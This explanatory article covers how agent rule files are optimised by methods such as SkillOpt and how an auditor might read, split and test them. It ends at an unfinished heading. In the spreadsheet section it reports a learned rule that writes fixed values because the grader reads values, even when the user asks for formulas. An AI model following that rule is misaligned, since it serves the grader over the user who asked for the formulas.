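# Auditing optimised rule files for AI agents: what reading learned instructions shows and what it misses

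## How an agent's rule file is optimised, and what an audit of it must show

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as opening a file or running code. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next one, until it submits an answer. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, files and memory, and sets limits on time or steps. The record of what the agent did and observed during one attempt at a task is called a trajectory.

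Developers can make such an agent better at a kind of work by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. That is expensive, and customers of the large commercial models often cannot do it. A cheaper method is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model a rule file to read before it starts. A rule file, which many papers call a skill, is a short document of plain-English instructions that the harness places in the model's context, the text the model can read while it works. A rule file for spreadsheet work might explain how to find the header row and what to check before saving.

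Some skills span several files. *SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a package with metadata that determines when the skill activates, a main body that the agent always loads on activation, and extra resources that it opens only when they seem relevant. An auditor has to read the whole package, including resources the agent rarely opens.

People write rule files for AI agents by hand, and other language models now write them too, using a search that keeps whichever version scores better. An auditor can ask the author of a hand-written rule why it is there, but an optimised rule has only a score and perhaps a log to explain it. The audit therefore relies heavily on whether the text itself makes the rule's purpose clear, which depends partly on how it was written.

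### From prompt optimisers to skill optimisers

The idea of letting a model rewrite its own instructions predates the skill file. The short history in *GraphSkillAA* (2026) starts with two systems for searching over prompts, ProTeGi (2023) and OPRO (2024). *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*, borrows the idea of a gradient from neural-network training. There, a gradient is the numerical direction in which to adjust each weight; TextGrad uses written criticism instead. One model answers a question, another criticises the answer, a further call turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and a last call rewrites the prompt. In one example, the starting prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a fixed answer format, and the model scored 77.8%. The rewritten prompt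 told it to list each item with its quantity, add up from the list and double-check the count, and it scored 91.9%. The method involves no calculus, and Wang and colleagues describe the same analogy in their own system as "conceptual rather than numeric".

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimiser more to read by including whole trajectories, with tool outputs and error messages. It also keeps a pool of prompts and picks the next one to revise from those with the top score on at least one validation task, so a prompt that is mediocre overall but good at unusual cases can still be chosen for revision. A revised prompt enters the pool if it improves on its parent over a small batch of tasks, and GEPA finally returns the prompt with the best validation average. Over six tasks, GEPA beat a reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts.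 Agrawal and colleagues credit the "interpretable nature" of language, by which they mean that a model can learn more from a sentence than from a score alone. Their claim is about how the optimiser learns and doesn't establish whether a human reader can audit the result.

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimises skill files rather than prompts. Its system runs a frozen agent over many tasks and gives each trajectory to an analyst model. Analysts of failures can open the files, compare the output with the right answer and try out a fix before proposing a patch. The system discards failures that they cannot explain. It then merges all the patches, level by level, into one file, favouring advice that recurs, but does not test the merged file on fresh tasks before adopting it. Ni and colleagues also found that the value of a patch often depends on which other patches are in the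 file, which makes it harder to audit a file one sentence at a time.

### The SkillOpt loop

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026, from Microsoft and three Chinese universities. Its main addition is the test that Trace2Skill leaves out. It divides a benchmark's tasks into three sets. The optimiser learns from the training set, the selection set serves only to accept or reject a candidate file, and the test set serves only to report the final score. For SearchQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with search results attached, Microsoft's *SkillOpt* code page gives the split as 400 training, 200 selection and 1,400 test questions.

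In each step, the frozen model first attempts a batch of 40 training tasks with the current rule file in its context. The harness records the trajectory of each attempt, which includes messages, tool calls, outputs and the final answer, and the benchmark's own scorer gives the attempt a mark between 0 and 1. A second language model, the optimiser model, then reads the trajectories in groups of eight, with failures and successes in separate groups. It proposes corrections based on the failures and useful habits based on the successes, leaving out habits the file already covers. The optimiser reads trajectories in groups because a single one tends to produce an anecdotal fix, while eight together may show the agent repeating the same mistake.

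Each proposal adds, replaces or deletes a passage in the existing text. The optimiser model merges the proposals from failures, merges those from successes, and then combines the two sets, giving priority to those from failures. As it merges, it drops duplicates, settles contradictions and estimates how many groups support each edit. It then ranks the remaining edits and keeps only the top few, up to a limit that falls from four per step to two over the run. Yang and colleagues call this limit a textual learning rate because it restricts how much the file can change from one version to the next.

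The surviving edits produce a candidate file, and the frozen model runs the whole selection set with it. SkillOpt adopts the candidate only if

average selection score (candidate) > average selection score (current file).

A tie counts as a rejection. Rejected edits go into a buffer along with the drop in score they caused, and the optimiser model receives that buffer in later steps of the same epoch. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the default is four epochs. Without the buffer, scores fell by 1.6 points on SearchQA, 4.6 on the spreadsheet benchmark and 2.4 on a mathematics benchmark.

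From the second epoch on, SkillOpt also makes a slower update. It runs 20 training tasks under both the rule file from the end of the previous epoch and the current one, then sorts the results into improvements, regressions, persistent failures and stable successes. The optimiser model uses this comparison to write guidance into a protected part of the rule file, which the ordinary steps cannot change. It also updates a memo about which kinds of edit tend to help. The memo guides later optimiser calls and never reaches the deployed agent.

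Microsoft Research's *SkillOpt* project page follows one run through these stages on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent does chores by text commands. The frozen model was GPT-5.4-mini and the optimiser model was GPT-5.5. The selection score rose from 68.6% to 81.4%. The candidate from the third step needed a slow update to rescue it. The fourth did better on the training tasks but worse on the selection set, so SkillOpt rejected it. A system without a selection test would have kept that edit. On the test set, the chosen file raised the agent's score from 70.9% to 85.8%.

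The selection test scores edits as a group, which matters to an auditor because a useless or harmful edit can be accepted alongside a useful one. Yang and colleagues describe the learned rules as "validated edit-by-edit", but the loop applies up to four edits together and scores the resulting file once. *GraphSkillAA* makes the same criticism of the whole family of methods, arguing that when the optimiser evaluates complete candidates, it is hard to validate or revert the parts separately.

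Luck can also easily affect the test's result. A candidate needs only one more correct answer out of 200 to be accepted, but a score near 85% on 200 questions has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. Comparing two files on the same questions removes some of that error, but the model's own randomness remains, and the published algorithm scores each version only once. At the default settings, the 400 SearchQA training questions make ten batches an epoch, so a run produces about forty candidates, any of which could be accepted by luck. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence for any particular sentence, though this doesn't cast doubt on the final test scores, which come from separate tasks. Later designs have kept the acceptance test and tried to make it more reliable. *SkillSpec* (2026) repeats its paired comparisons before accepting anything, and reports that a successor called SkillOpt-Lite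 dropped the layered merging but kept an independent validation test.

In the paper, the slow update must pass the selection set like any other edit. The public code now skips this test by default and writes the slow-update guidance into both the current and the best file, unless the user switches the gate back on. On the spreadsheet benchmark, a run without the private memo scored 75.7, and removing the slow update as well lowered the score to 55.0. An auditor who receives a SkillOpt file should therefore find out which setting produced it. The exported file alone does not show this, so the auditor needs the run's output folder, which holds the configuration, a snapshot of the file at every step, the patches and the evaluations.

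### What comes out

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as both the frozen model and the optimiser model, and the average test score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8 with no rule file to 82.3 with the optimised one. The table lists these results with the size of each file in tokens (word fragments, each about three-quarters of an English word).

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score, no file | Score, optimised file | Tokens at start | Tokens at end | Accepted updates |
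|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Short factual questions | 77.7 | 87.3 | 16 | 857 | 4 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing workbooks with code | 41.8 | 80.7 | 224 | 1,995 | 4 |
| OfficeQA | Questions about office documents | 33.1 | 72.1 | 145 | 883 | 1 |
| DocVQA | Questions about document images | 78.8 | 91.2 | 81 | 959 | 3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Multiple-choice mathematics | 37.6 | 66.9 | 154 | 379 | 1 |
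| ALFWorld | Simulated household chores | 83.6 | 95.5 | 516 | 1,321 | 2 |

Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with six other models, and with GPT-5.5 inside two commercial coding harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In all 52 combinations they measured, SkillOpt matched or beat hand-written files, files a model wrote in one go, and other optimisers including TextGrad, GEPA and Trace2Skill.

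These are big gains for a page or two of text, though they look somewhat larger because the comparison is with no file. Hand-written files average about 73.7 on the same six benchmarks, so the optimiser's advantage over a human expert is closer to nine points than twenty-four. The headline scores for SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench (87.3, 80.7 and 66.9) are also higher than the default settings give in the paper's own ablations (87.1, 77.5 and 61.3). Each headline score equals the best test score in the sweep of optimiser settings, excluding runs on a different data split. If the reported settings were chosen by test score, the test set was used for selection as well as evaluation. With the default scores instead, the average would be 80.8, still a large improvement.

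The table's right-hand columns show that the files stay under 2,000 tokens and contain only one to four accepted updates. Yang and colleagues write that these two facts "mean the deployed artifact is interpretable". The learned rules also look procedural. The six in the paper, one per benchmark, name no particular question, file or entity, and resemble what a thoughtful practitioner might write. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the optimiser found transferable knowledge and did not merely overfit. They write that a domain practitioner can "read, audit, and edit the deployed artifact in minutes". Microsoft's *SkillOpt* blog post likewise calls the file "readable, auditable, and transferable".

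The observations are accurate but incomplete. The longest file is about 1,500 words, which takes six or seven minutes to read, but the number of accepted updates is a poor guide to how much there is to check. OfficeQA's single update took the file from 145 tokens to 883, adding several paragraphs of instructions that were all accepted on the basis of one comparison of scores.

The procedural style of the rules is also weaker evidence that their lessons are general than it would be if it had emerged unprompted. The optimiser model is instructed to write that way. Its prompt for analysing failures requires generalisable edits and forbids hardcoding task-specific values, and its ranking prompt gives priority to general principles over advice about particular entities. A capable model can phrase a rule in general terms whether or not the underlying lesson is general.

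### Four meanings of "interpretable"

The larger difficulty is that "interpretable" could mean at least four things here, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| The sentences can be understood | Have a competent reader restate each rule and name an action that would follow it and one that would break it. |
| A reader can predict behaviour from them | Have the reader write down what the agent will do on an unseen task, then run the agent. |
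| The sentences cause the behaviour | Remove or alter one rule, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent acts differently. |
| Nothing important is missing from them | Look for regular behaviour in the deployed agent that no sentence in the file accounts for. |

Keeping a rule file short mainly makes it easier to understand. A 900-token file in ordinary English that doesn't refer to cases the reader has never seen is easier to follow than a sprawling one. SkillOpt's files are probably easy to follow, and very few other ways of adapting a model produce anything a layperson could read.

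Predicting an agent's behaviour is harder, because it depends on the model as well as the text. Ni and colleagues gave Anthropic's official, human-written spreadsheet skill to two models of the same Qwen family and scored them on a verified set of spreadsheet tasks. The larger model's score rose from 27.67% without the skill to 48.33% with it, while the smaller model's fell from 19.00% to 9.67%. A reader could have understood every sentence of the skill without foreseeing that it would help one model and hurt the other.

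SkillOpt's main experiment shows that the file as a whole causes the higher scores on the six benchmarks, because the model, harness and scorer are the same with and without the file. It does not show that any given rule contributes. The model might have behaved the same way without the rule, or ignored it, while another sentence in the same update raised the scores.

The whole-file effect does not hold everywhere either. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations, including SkillOpt, on simulated trading tasks. It defines the state-use effect as the agent's average score with its learned file minus its average score when it loses access to the file at test time. The effect was +1.238 for the best method and −0.032, or about zero, for SkillOpt, even though the SkillOpt agent beat a non-learning baseline by 0.763 on unseen tasks close to the ones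 it had learned from. The setting was unlike SkillOpt's own, with only five opportunities to update and noisy market feedback, so the result is weak evidence about the spreadsheet file. But it shows that an agent with a legible learned file in its context can beat a baseline even when the file makes no measurable difference to its score.

Completeness is the most demanding of the four, and a good score cannot establish it. As Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIND-Skill*, a capable agent may reason its way past gaps in its instructions, and a weak one may fail despite adequate guidance. They therefore give a frozen agent the task and the skill, withhold the original trajectory, and have it try to reproduce the procedure. A judge model then compares the tactics in the two trajectories, ignoring details such as variable names. If the agent cannot rebuild the procedure, the text may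 well be missing something. If it succeeds, the text may still be incomplete, because the agent can fill a gap with what it learned in training and leave no sign of it. For successful reconstructions, Li and colleagues' view of the comparison as a clean signal of the skill's quality therefore seems too generous.

An auditor reading a SkillOpt file sees only the final rules. The SearchQA run used 213.8 million tokens of trajectories and optimiser calls to produce 857 tokens of rules. The effect of those rules also depends on the model's habits, which the file doesn't record, and on the harness's tools and limits.

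## Reading the file rule by rule

An auditor starts by splitting the rule file into individual rules. A sentence often contains more than one, because an optimiser model can pack several instructions into it. If an agent could follow one part of a sentence while breaking another, the auditor treats the parts as separate rules and lists each on its own line beside the original wording.

For each rule, the auditor then writes out five parts. The trigger is the situation that makes the rule apply. The action is what the agent does, described so that someone could look for it in a trajectory, as in "open every sheet before writing" but not "be careful with sheets". The scope is the range of tasks, files or objects the rule covers. Exceptions are cases in that range where the agent should do something else. The stopping condition is whatever ends the action, such as finding the object or running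 out of attempts. Many parts will be missing from the text, and the auditor should leave them blank instead of filling in the probable meaning. A blank marks where the agent falls back on the frozen model's default behaviour.

The layout of the file helps an auditor a little. According to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*, a SkillOpt file is plain Markdown, with comment markers around the protected part that only the slow update can write, so an auditor can tell that guidance apart from the rest. An optional setting, off by default, adds an appendix where the optimiser model restates valid rules that the agent failed to follow. With that setting on, a rule that appears in both the body and the appendix is probably one the agent has skipped at least once.

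### Rules with labelled parts

Some systems store the parts separately from the start. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from Zep AI that compiles skills from an agent's past attempts and stores each one as a structured contract. One group of fields covers when to use the skill, when not to, what must already be true, and which tools and environments it suits. The other covers the procedure: ordered steps, decisions, expected observations, outputs, completion criteria, stop conditions, and known failures with their remedies. The compiler cites recorded events as evidence for the fields, so a reviewer can check the fields against those events.

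Their printed example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household. The skill applies when the user asks for a cool item in a receptacle, and it has eight steps, six of them with an expected observation. For instance, when the agent reaches the cooling appliance, it should see that the appliance is closed, and the next step is to open it. The only termination condition is to stop after sending the message that the task is complete. Writing the skill out this way makes its gaps easy to spot. No printed step covers an appliance that is already open, and the termination condition wouldn't end a search for an item that never turns up.

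A contract's field for failures can be empty because, as Chalef and colleagues point out, the evidence for a new skill may contain no failures. Their service drops empty sections from the version the agent reads, so an auditor should ask for the review version, which also marks the evidence.

Exceptions deserve particular attention because they can reverse a prediction. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability*, learn written rules for classifying text, each with a trigger pattern, exceptions and examples. One rule predicts that a hospital patient will be readmitted if the patient goes home before biopsy results are back and has a specialist appointment within days or weeks. An exception covers a pending biopsy with no confirmed disease. For a patient with suspicious liver spots, a model without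 the rules wrongly predicted readmission, as would someone who had read only the trigger. The trained classifier correctly predicted no readmission, because nothing yet showed active cancer.

Each of these classification rules either fires or abstains, and a fixed order of priority resolves any conflict. An ordinary rule file has no such order, so two rules can apply at once and give conflicting instructions, with nothing in the text to decide between them. The auditor should therefore also list the rules that can conflict. Words like "otherwise" need similar care. Zhou and colleagues observe that a rule deep in a chain of "else" clauses is really a long one, since it applies only when none of the earlier rules do.

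### The six printed rules

Yang and colleagues quote one learned rule per benchmark from the final files of the GPT-5.5 runs. Each rule is a single sentence, but together the six contain about sixteen separate instructions for the agent.

| Benchmark | Stated trigger | What the agent should do | Words to pin down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | None | Infer the type of answer from the clue; give the shortest standard name; choose one that the evidence supports | "canonical", "co-occurring", "distinctive" |
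| SpreadsheetBench | None | Look over the workbook's structure and formulas; write finished values that don't depend on Excel recalculating; fill the whole range requested | "full requested target range" |
| OfficeQA | None | Rely mainly on the parsed pages; fix the table, date and unit; give only the rounded figure | "oracle", "primary", "lock" |
| DocVQA | Tables, forms, charts and legends | Match the question to one row, header or field; copy only the text that lines up with it | "exact", "aligned" |
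| LiveMathematicianBench | Multiple-choice questions about the strongest statement | Rank the options by strength; prefer a justified stronger option to a true but weaker one | "justified" |
| ALFWorld | None for the rule as a whole | Keep a record of places visited and places left; vary the search after repeated failures; don't go back to the destination before holding the target | "horizon-aware", "repeated", "same-type" |

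None of the six rules has an exception, and only the DocVQA and mathematics rules limit the tasks they cover. Only the ALFWorld rule has an explicit end point. It bans the agent from going back to the destination until the agent has picked up the target.

Five of the sixteen demands concern **answer format**: the short name in SearchQA, the finished values and the complete range in SpreadsheetBench, the bare figure in OfficeQA and the copied text in DocVQA. These are the easiest to check, because the agent's output shows whether it complied, but the answer can still be hard to predict from the rule. In the SearchQA rule, "shortest" and "canonical" conflict whenever the standard name is long, so one reader would expect "Kennedy" and another "John F. Kennedy". The DocVQA rule works when the answer is printed on the page. If the question is how many rows show a late payment, there may be nothing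 to copy, and a reader can't tell from the rule whether the agent will count the rows or copy a nearby number.

The spreadsheet rule is clearer, at least as printed. A user who asks for a formula should expect to get fixed numbers. But when Yang and colleagues describe how a spreadsheet file developed over a run, they give the rule a condition that the printed sentence lacks: the agent should write values when the grader reads cell values, even if the prompt mentions functions such as XLOOKUP. A reader of that version might well expect formulas to return in an office where nobody is grading. The described run scored 78.9 on the test set and the headline run 80.7, so the two versions may come from different files. (Whether the rule helps anyone besides the grader is a separate question.)

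Another five rules concern the **choice of evidence**. The final answer often doesn't show whether the agent followed them, because the agent can reach the right answer from the wrong passage. In SearchQA, one careful reader might take "distinctive" evidence to mean the passage containing the rarest detail in the clue, while another might focus on "co-occurring" and look for the name that appears beside the most details. If a rare detail appears next to one name and several common details next to another, they will predict different answers.

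The OfficeQA rule makes the parsed pages "primary evidence". This could mean that the agent ignores everything else, or that it uses other sources when the pages are garbled. In benchmarks, an "oracle" page is usually one known in advance to be the right source, and an agent working outside the benchmark may have no such pages.

The instruction to prefer a stronger theorem fits this group loosely, since it depends on how much support the agent needs. For example, the claim that a function is differentiable is stronger than the claim that it is continuous. If the argument for differentiability has a subtle gap, a reader who takes "justified" to mean "proved" will expect the agent to choose continuity, while a reader who takes it to mean "well supported" will expect it to choose differentiability. This disagreement matters more than most because it arises on the questions where preferring the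 stronger statement is risky.

Four demands set the **order of work**. The agent must infer the answer type before choosing an answer, inspect a workbook before writing to it, rank theorems before selecting one, and pick up the target before returning to the destination. (DocVQA's matching step is also ordered, but it mainly affects which text the agent uses.) Tool calls show the order in the spreadsheet and household tasks. In the mathematics task the order may not be visible, because an agent that picks an option and then ranks the rest to fit can submit the same letter as one that ranks them all before choosing.

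The Decoder, a technology news site, paraphrased the rule about the destination to mean that the agent avoids going there before it has picked up the object. The rule's wording is "avoid revisiting the destination", which permits a first visit. If the job is to wash a mug and put it on the desk, and the dirty mug is already on the desk, an agent that followed The Decoder's version would not look there for it.

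That leaves one demand about **memory of progress** and one **stopping rule**, both from ALFWorld. "Horizon-aware" presumably refers to the number of steps remaining, since the benchmark allows at most 50. It could mean that the agent should search differently as the limit approaches, or only that it should keep a running count. It is also unclear whether the agent writes its ledger down, and an auditor can't inspect a ledger kept only in unrecorded reasoning. "Repeated" failures could reasonably mean two or five, so the text doesn't settle when the agent should vary its search.

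It makes sense that ALFWorld, with its long searches, produced the rules about memory and stopping. But an OfficeQA agent can make up to 24 tool calls and a SpreadsheetBench agent can take up to 30 turns, and their printed rules don't cover what to do when work isn't making progress. An auditor should check whether the full files do.

Vague wording can be useful, since a capable model may apply "distinctive" more sensibly than a fixed threshold. The benchmark score was also measured with that word in the file. Changing "repeated" to "three" would make the rule easier to check, but the new rule would be untested on the selection set. At this stage the auditor should write both readings next to the sentence without changing it.

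### Getting the whole file

The paper prints six sentences, about 120 words, from files that total 6,394 tokens, or roughly 4,800 words. That is about 2.5% of the text. Yang and colleagues chose these rules as representative, but an audit can't rely on a sample chosen by the people who made the file. Their accounts of how two files developed show what else a file can contain. An ALFWorld file for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, required object names to match exactly, so that the agent wouldn't substitute a cup for a mug. The spreadsheet file covered formatting, blank cells, mismatched data types and a final check of the saved workbook. Any of these rules could qualify or contradict a printed one.

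Some complete files are public in the `ckpt` folder of the SkillOpt code repository. Microsoft's guide mentions trained files for all six benchmarks, but on the repository's front page, Yang and colleagues describe a first batch with only a subset of the GPT-5.5 files. Both pages give a location for the SearchQA file, so it is a sensible place to start. According to the front page, the published files come from the paper's gated procedure, not the code's current default.

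### Whether readers can predict the agent

By splitting a file, an auditor can see what its sentences mean, but the auditor also needs to know whether a reader can use them to predict what the agent will do. Interpretability researchers call this kind of property simulatability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) uses the term for a model simple enough that a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No agent built on a large language model is close to that simple, because even though a person can keep a 900-token rule file in mind, the calculation uses billions of weights.

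A looser test is whether some text about a model lets people predict its answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues compared such predictions with the models' actual answers. The explanations had low precision, meaning that predictions based on them were often wrong, and more plausible explanations were no more precise. Unlike an explanation, a rule file is something the model reads before it acts, but an auditor who finds a rule convincing may still wrongly predict what the model will do.

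There is better evidence that people can understand learned rules and act on them. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024), a language model compared an agent's best and worst attempts and wrote a rule to distinguish them. The rule then guided the agent's learning. The researchers also gave such rules to people, in one study with mazes and two in which participants reconstructed images. The rules significantly improved people's performance.

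A person given the agent's written rule could solve the maze faster and still know little about the agent's next turn. Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for cases where language can't capture everything the agent does. In the maze, an agent working from text alone failed completely, but written rules helped an agent that also learned from trial and error.

A skill written by a model can also make an agent worse. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested model-written skills in 150 combinations of skill writer, agent and type of task. The skills lowered the agent's score in a quarter of all combinations and in 47% of those in ALFWorld. Stronger models don't necessarily write better skills. On the spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored highest when the six agents worked without skills, but the skills it wrote helped least on average,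 and those from the lightweight Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite helped most. The study measured scores, not whether a reader can foresee particular actions, but its results are a good reason to run the agent with a file before approving it.

Developers who maintain skills already have trouble connecting text to behaviour. For *SkillLens*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people with experience of the work, and one industry engineer said it was time-consuming to trace a final result back to a change in the skill. They then built a tool that links each version of a skill to the affected cases, trajectories and outputs. In a study with 20 participants, the tool made diagnosis and revision easier and less demanding than a baseline system did. The study measured completion time, workload and the quality of evidence, among other things, but not whether participants could predict an agent's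 behaviour on a new task. An auditor who wants to know that has to test it.

### A prediction test

The auditor takes tasks from outside the training and selection sets and writes yes-or-no questions about events that a trajectory will show. For a spreadsheet agent, one question might be whether it reads the existing formulas before its first write. Some tasks should come in pairs that differ only in a detail relevant to a rule's trigger or scope. One prompt could ask for the total of a column and the other for a formula that calculates it. Like the penguin question, such a pair shows whether the reader knows where the rule stops applying.

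Before anyone runs the agent, several readers study the rule file and separately predict how the agent will behave on each task with the file loaded. For each prediction, they cite the rule behind it or note that no rule applies. A second group predicts the same behaviour from the same tasks and description of the model and tools, but without seeing the file. This comparison is necessary because people can predict much of an agent's behaviour from common sense, and the auditor shouldn't credit the file for that. The auditor then runs the agent, preferably several times per task because its behaviour varies, and someone who hasn't seen the predictions marks the trajectories.

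Here is how the results might look for 20 spreadsheet tasks, with one reader in each group and one run per task. All the counts are invented.

| Behaviour in question | Tasks where the agent did it | Correct predictions with the file | Correct predictions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads existing formulas before writing | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Leaves fixed values, not formulas, in the target cells | 17 | 17 | 6 |
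| Stops to report that the requested range is unclear | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Total, out of 60 predictions | | 46 | 35 |

The reader with the file is right 77% of the time, which sounds impressive until one looks at the other column. The benefit of having the file is

46/60 − 35/60 = 11/60, or about 18 percentage points,

and practically all of it comes from the question about fixed values. Almost anyone would expect a competent agent to read the formulas before writing. Neither reader can predict when the agent will report an unclear range, because in this example the file has no rule about it. The auditor could fairly conclude that the text is informative about one behaviour out of three.

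The result for fixed values is unlikely to be luck, even with so few tasks. Suppose the reader with the file answered yes every time, and the other reader answered yes on only three tasks, all correctly. Then only the reader with the file got 14 of the tasks right, and only the other reader got a different three right. If each of those 17 tasks were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 80 trials. The calculation covers variation between tasks but not between people, so a real test needs more than one reader in each group.

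The wrong predictions deserve as much attention as the total. In three tasks the agent left formulas in the cells when the reader expected values, and the auditor should open those trajectories. The agent may have ignored a rule that plainly applied, in which case rewording the rule may not help much. Or all three prompts may have asked for a sheet that updates itself, and the agent may treat such requests as an unwritten exception. In that case, the auditor can add the exception to the notes, marked as a guess, and test it on new paired tasks. If several readers had the file and disagreed about what the agent would do, the wording is probably the problem.

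## Procedural constraints and loop breakers: written rules compared with enforced ones

A prediction test sometimes shows that an agent broke a rule that plainly applied. Agents are probably most likely to break rules about getting stuck, because they have to follow them when their work is already going wrong. One such rule is a loop breaker, which requires an agent to stop repeating an action that isn't working and do something else. Developers can write a loop breaker as a sentence in the rule file, which the model has to recall and apply, or as code in the harness, which runs whether or not the model recalls the rule.

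### Why agents repeat themselves

Estimates of how often agents repeat themselves vary with the agent and the definition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as repeating itself when it calls the same tool with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row, and reports this in 12.4% of one model's samples. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), repeats made up about 21% of one web agent's actions and 19% of another's.

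In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. They were developing LoopRoute, a program that detects loops and briefly hands control to a larger model. On its own, with up to 100 actions per task, Jev failed 30 of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, and in all 30 it fell into a loop and ran out of actions. In MapReader, a text game about navigating and fetching things, it solved all 36 tasks in which it didn't loop and only 3 of the 64 in which it did. Five of the seven larger models they tested, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5, solved every ALFWorld task, so loops there are mostly a problem for small, fast or older models.

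An agent that doesn't know where a mug is may repeat itself because it has nothing better to try, so a loop isn't always the cause of a failure. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), more looping was associated with less success on a mechanical puzzle (correlation −0.69). But *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) includes an ALFWorld case in which an agent repeated itself less and also succeeded less.

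Agents repeat failed actions partly because of how the harness reports failure. It normally adds the failed action and the error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue, assuming the model will learn from the error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested that assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Before an attempt, the models on average gave the call that was about to fail a probability of 0.06 among four candidate actions. Once the transcript contained the failed call and its error message, the probability was 0.54. Most of the rise remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the failed call's text alone, which the models tend to copy.

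These models are tiny by current standards. Within each family the effect was weaker in the larger model, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to much bigger ones. On average, the models repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, but nearly all of those repeats came from one family, SmolLM2. Deleting the failed attempt and letting the agent try again made the problem worse, multiplying exact repeats by 2.6. This put the agent back in the situation that had produced the mistake, so it tended to make the same mistake again.

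Sampling settings matter for a similar reason. At a low temperature, a model picks its most likely action nearly every time. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* studied agents built on diffusion language models and found more repetition at lower temperatures in 21 of 24 comparisons.

### The ALFWorld file

Yang and colleagues describe how SkillOpt wrote loop breakers into one ALFWorld file. The frozen model was GPT-5.4-nano, and the starting file gave a generic plan: search for the object, take it, transform it if necessary (by cleaning, heating or cooling it), and place it at the destination. The accepted edits added several things:

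- exact object names;
- a memory of visited places, so that the agent tries somewhere new before returning to a likely place it has already searched;
- progress locks for tasks with two objects, presumably to stop the agent from undoing the half it has finished;
- direct completion, meaning that an agent that can clean, heat, cool or place the object now does so, instead of examining, closing or checking something again.

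The memory of visited places and the direct-completion rules both work as loop breakers. With the revised file, the test score rose from 49.3% (66 of 134 tasks) to 74.6% (100 tasks).

That gain comes from the whole revised file. Using exact names could account for a good part of it, since an agent that delivers a cup instead of a mug fails without ever looping. Yang and colleagues didn't test a version without the loop breakers. Their component ablations don't cover ALFWorld, and they remove parts of the optimiser rather than rules from the file. The score also doesn't show whether the agent repeated itself less. Results for this model vary between runs, and the main results give it 69.4% on the same benchmark, which is seven fewer tasks completed.

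The loop breakers are sensible advice, but they may not have helped. A human expert's ALFWorld file was presumably sensible too, and it lowered the same model's score from 34.3% to 29.9%.

### What a model has to do to obey a loop breaker

The ALFWorld rule that Yang and colleagues print comes from a different run, with GPT-5.5 as the frozen model. It requires the agent to "diversify search after repeated same-type failures". To obey, the agent has to notice that it is repeating itself, count the attempts, judge that the failures are the same type, and choose something else to do.

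Loops are hard to notice because they needn't contain the same action twice in a row. In one LoopRoute trajectory, Jev was supposed to put a cool tomato in the microwave but put it there without cooling it. It then examined the microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed the door and examined the microwave again. Each action differed from the one before and looked reasonable on its own. Without help, Jev never finished the task.

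The agent also has to count its attempts. A language model has no built-in counter, so it must find the earlier attempts in its transcript or keep a tally in its notes. On a long task, the harness may replace old parts of the transcript with a summary, and a summary like "searched the cabinets" omits the number of searches. According to *DeLoop* (2026), loops persist even with summaries designed to preserve past actions.

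The wording also leaves the agent to decide which failures count as the same. Suppose the agent has opened four of six cabinets and found no mug. If it treats each cabinet as a separate matter, it will never see a repeated failure and may keep opening doors until it runs out of steps. If it treats all four as the same failure, it will stop searching the cabinets, even though the mug may be in the fifth.

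Even an agent that gets this far can choose badly. To measure how much this matters, Yu and colleagues gave Jev two simple loop breakers and no help from a larger model. Rank replaced a blocked action with the next-best action on Jev's own list, while Requery took blocked actions off the list and asked Jev again. In MapReader, Rank and Requery cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42 and 37, but success rose only from 39% to 62%. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose up to two actions after each detected loop, success reached 97%, even though 282 excess repeats remained. Stopping the repetition therefore brought less than half of the total improvement, and the rest came from better choices about what to do next.

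If an agent managed each of the four steps 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would obey the rule in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. The 90% is invented, and real steps are surely related, but the example shows how an agent can break a short rule a third of the time even when it looks reliable at every step.

### How reliably models follow written rules

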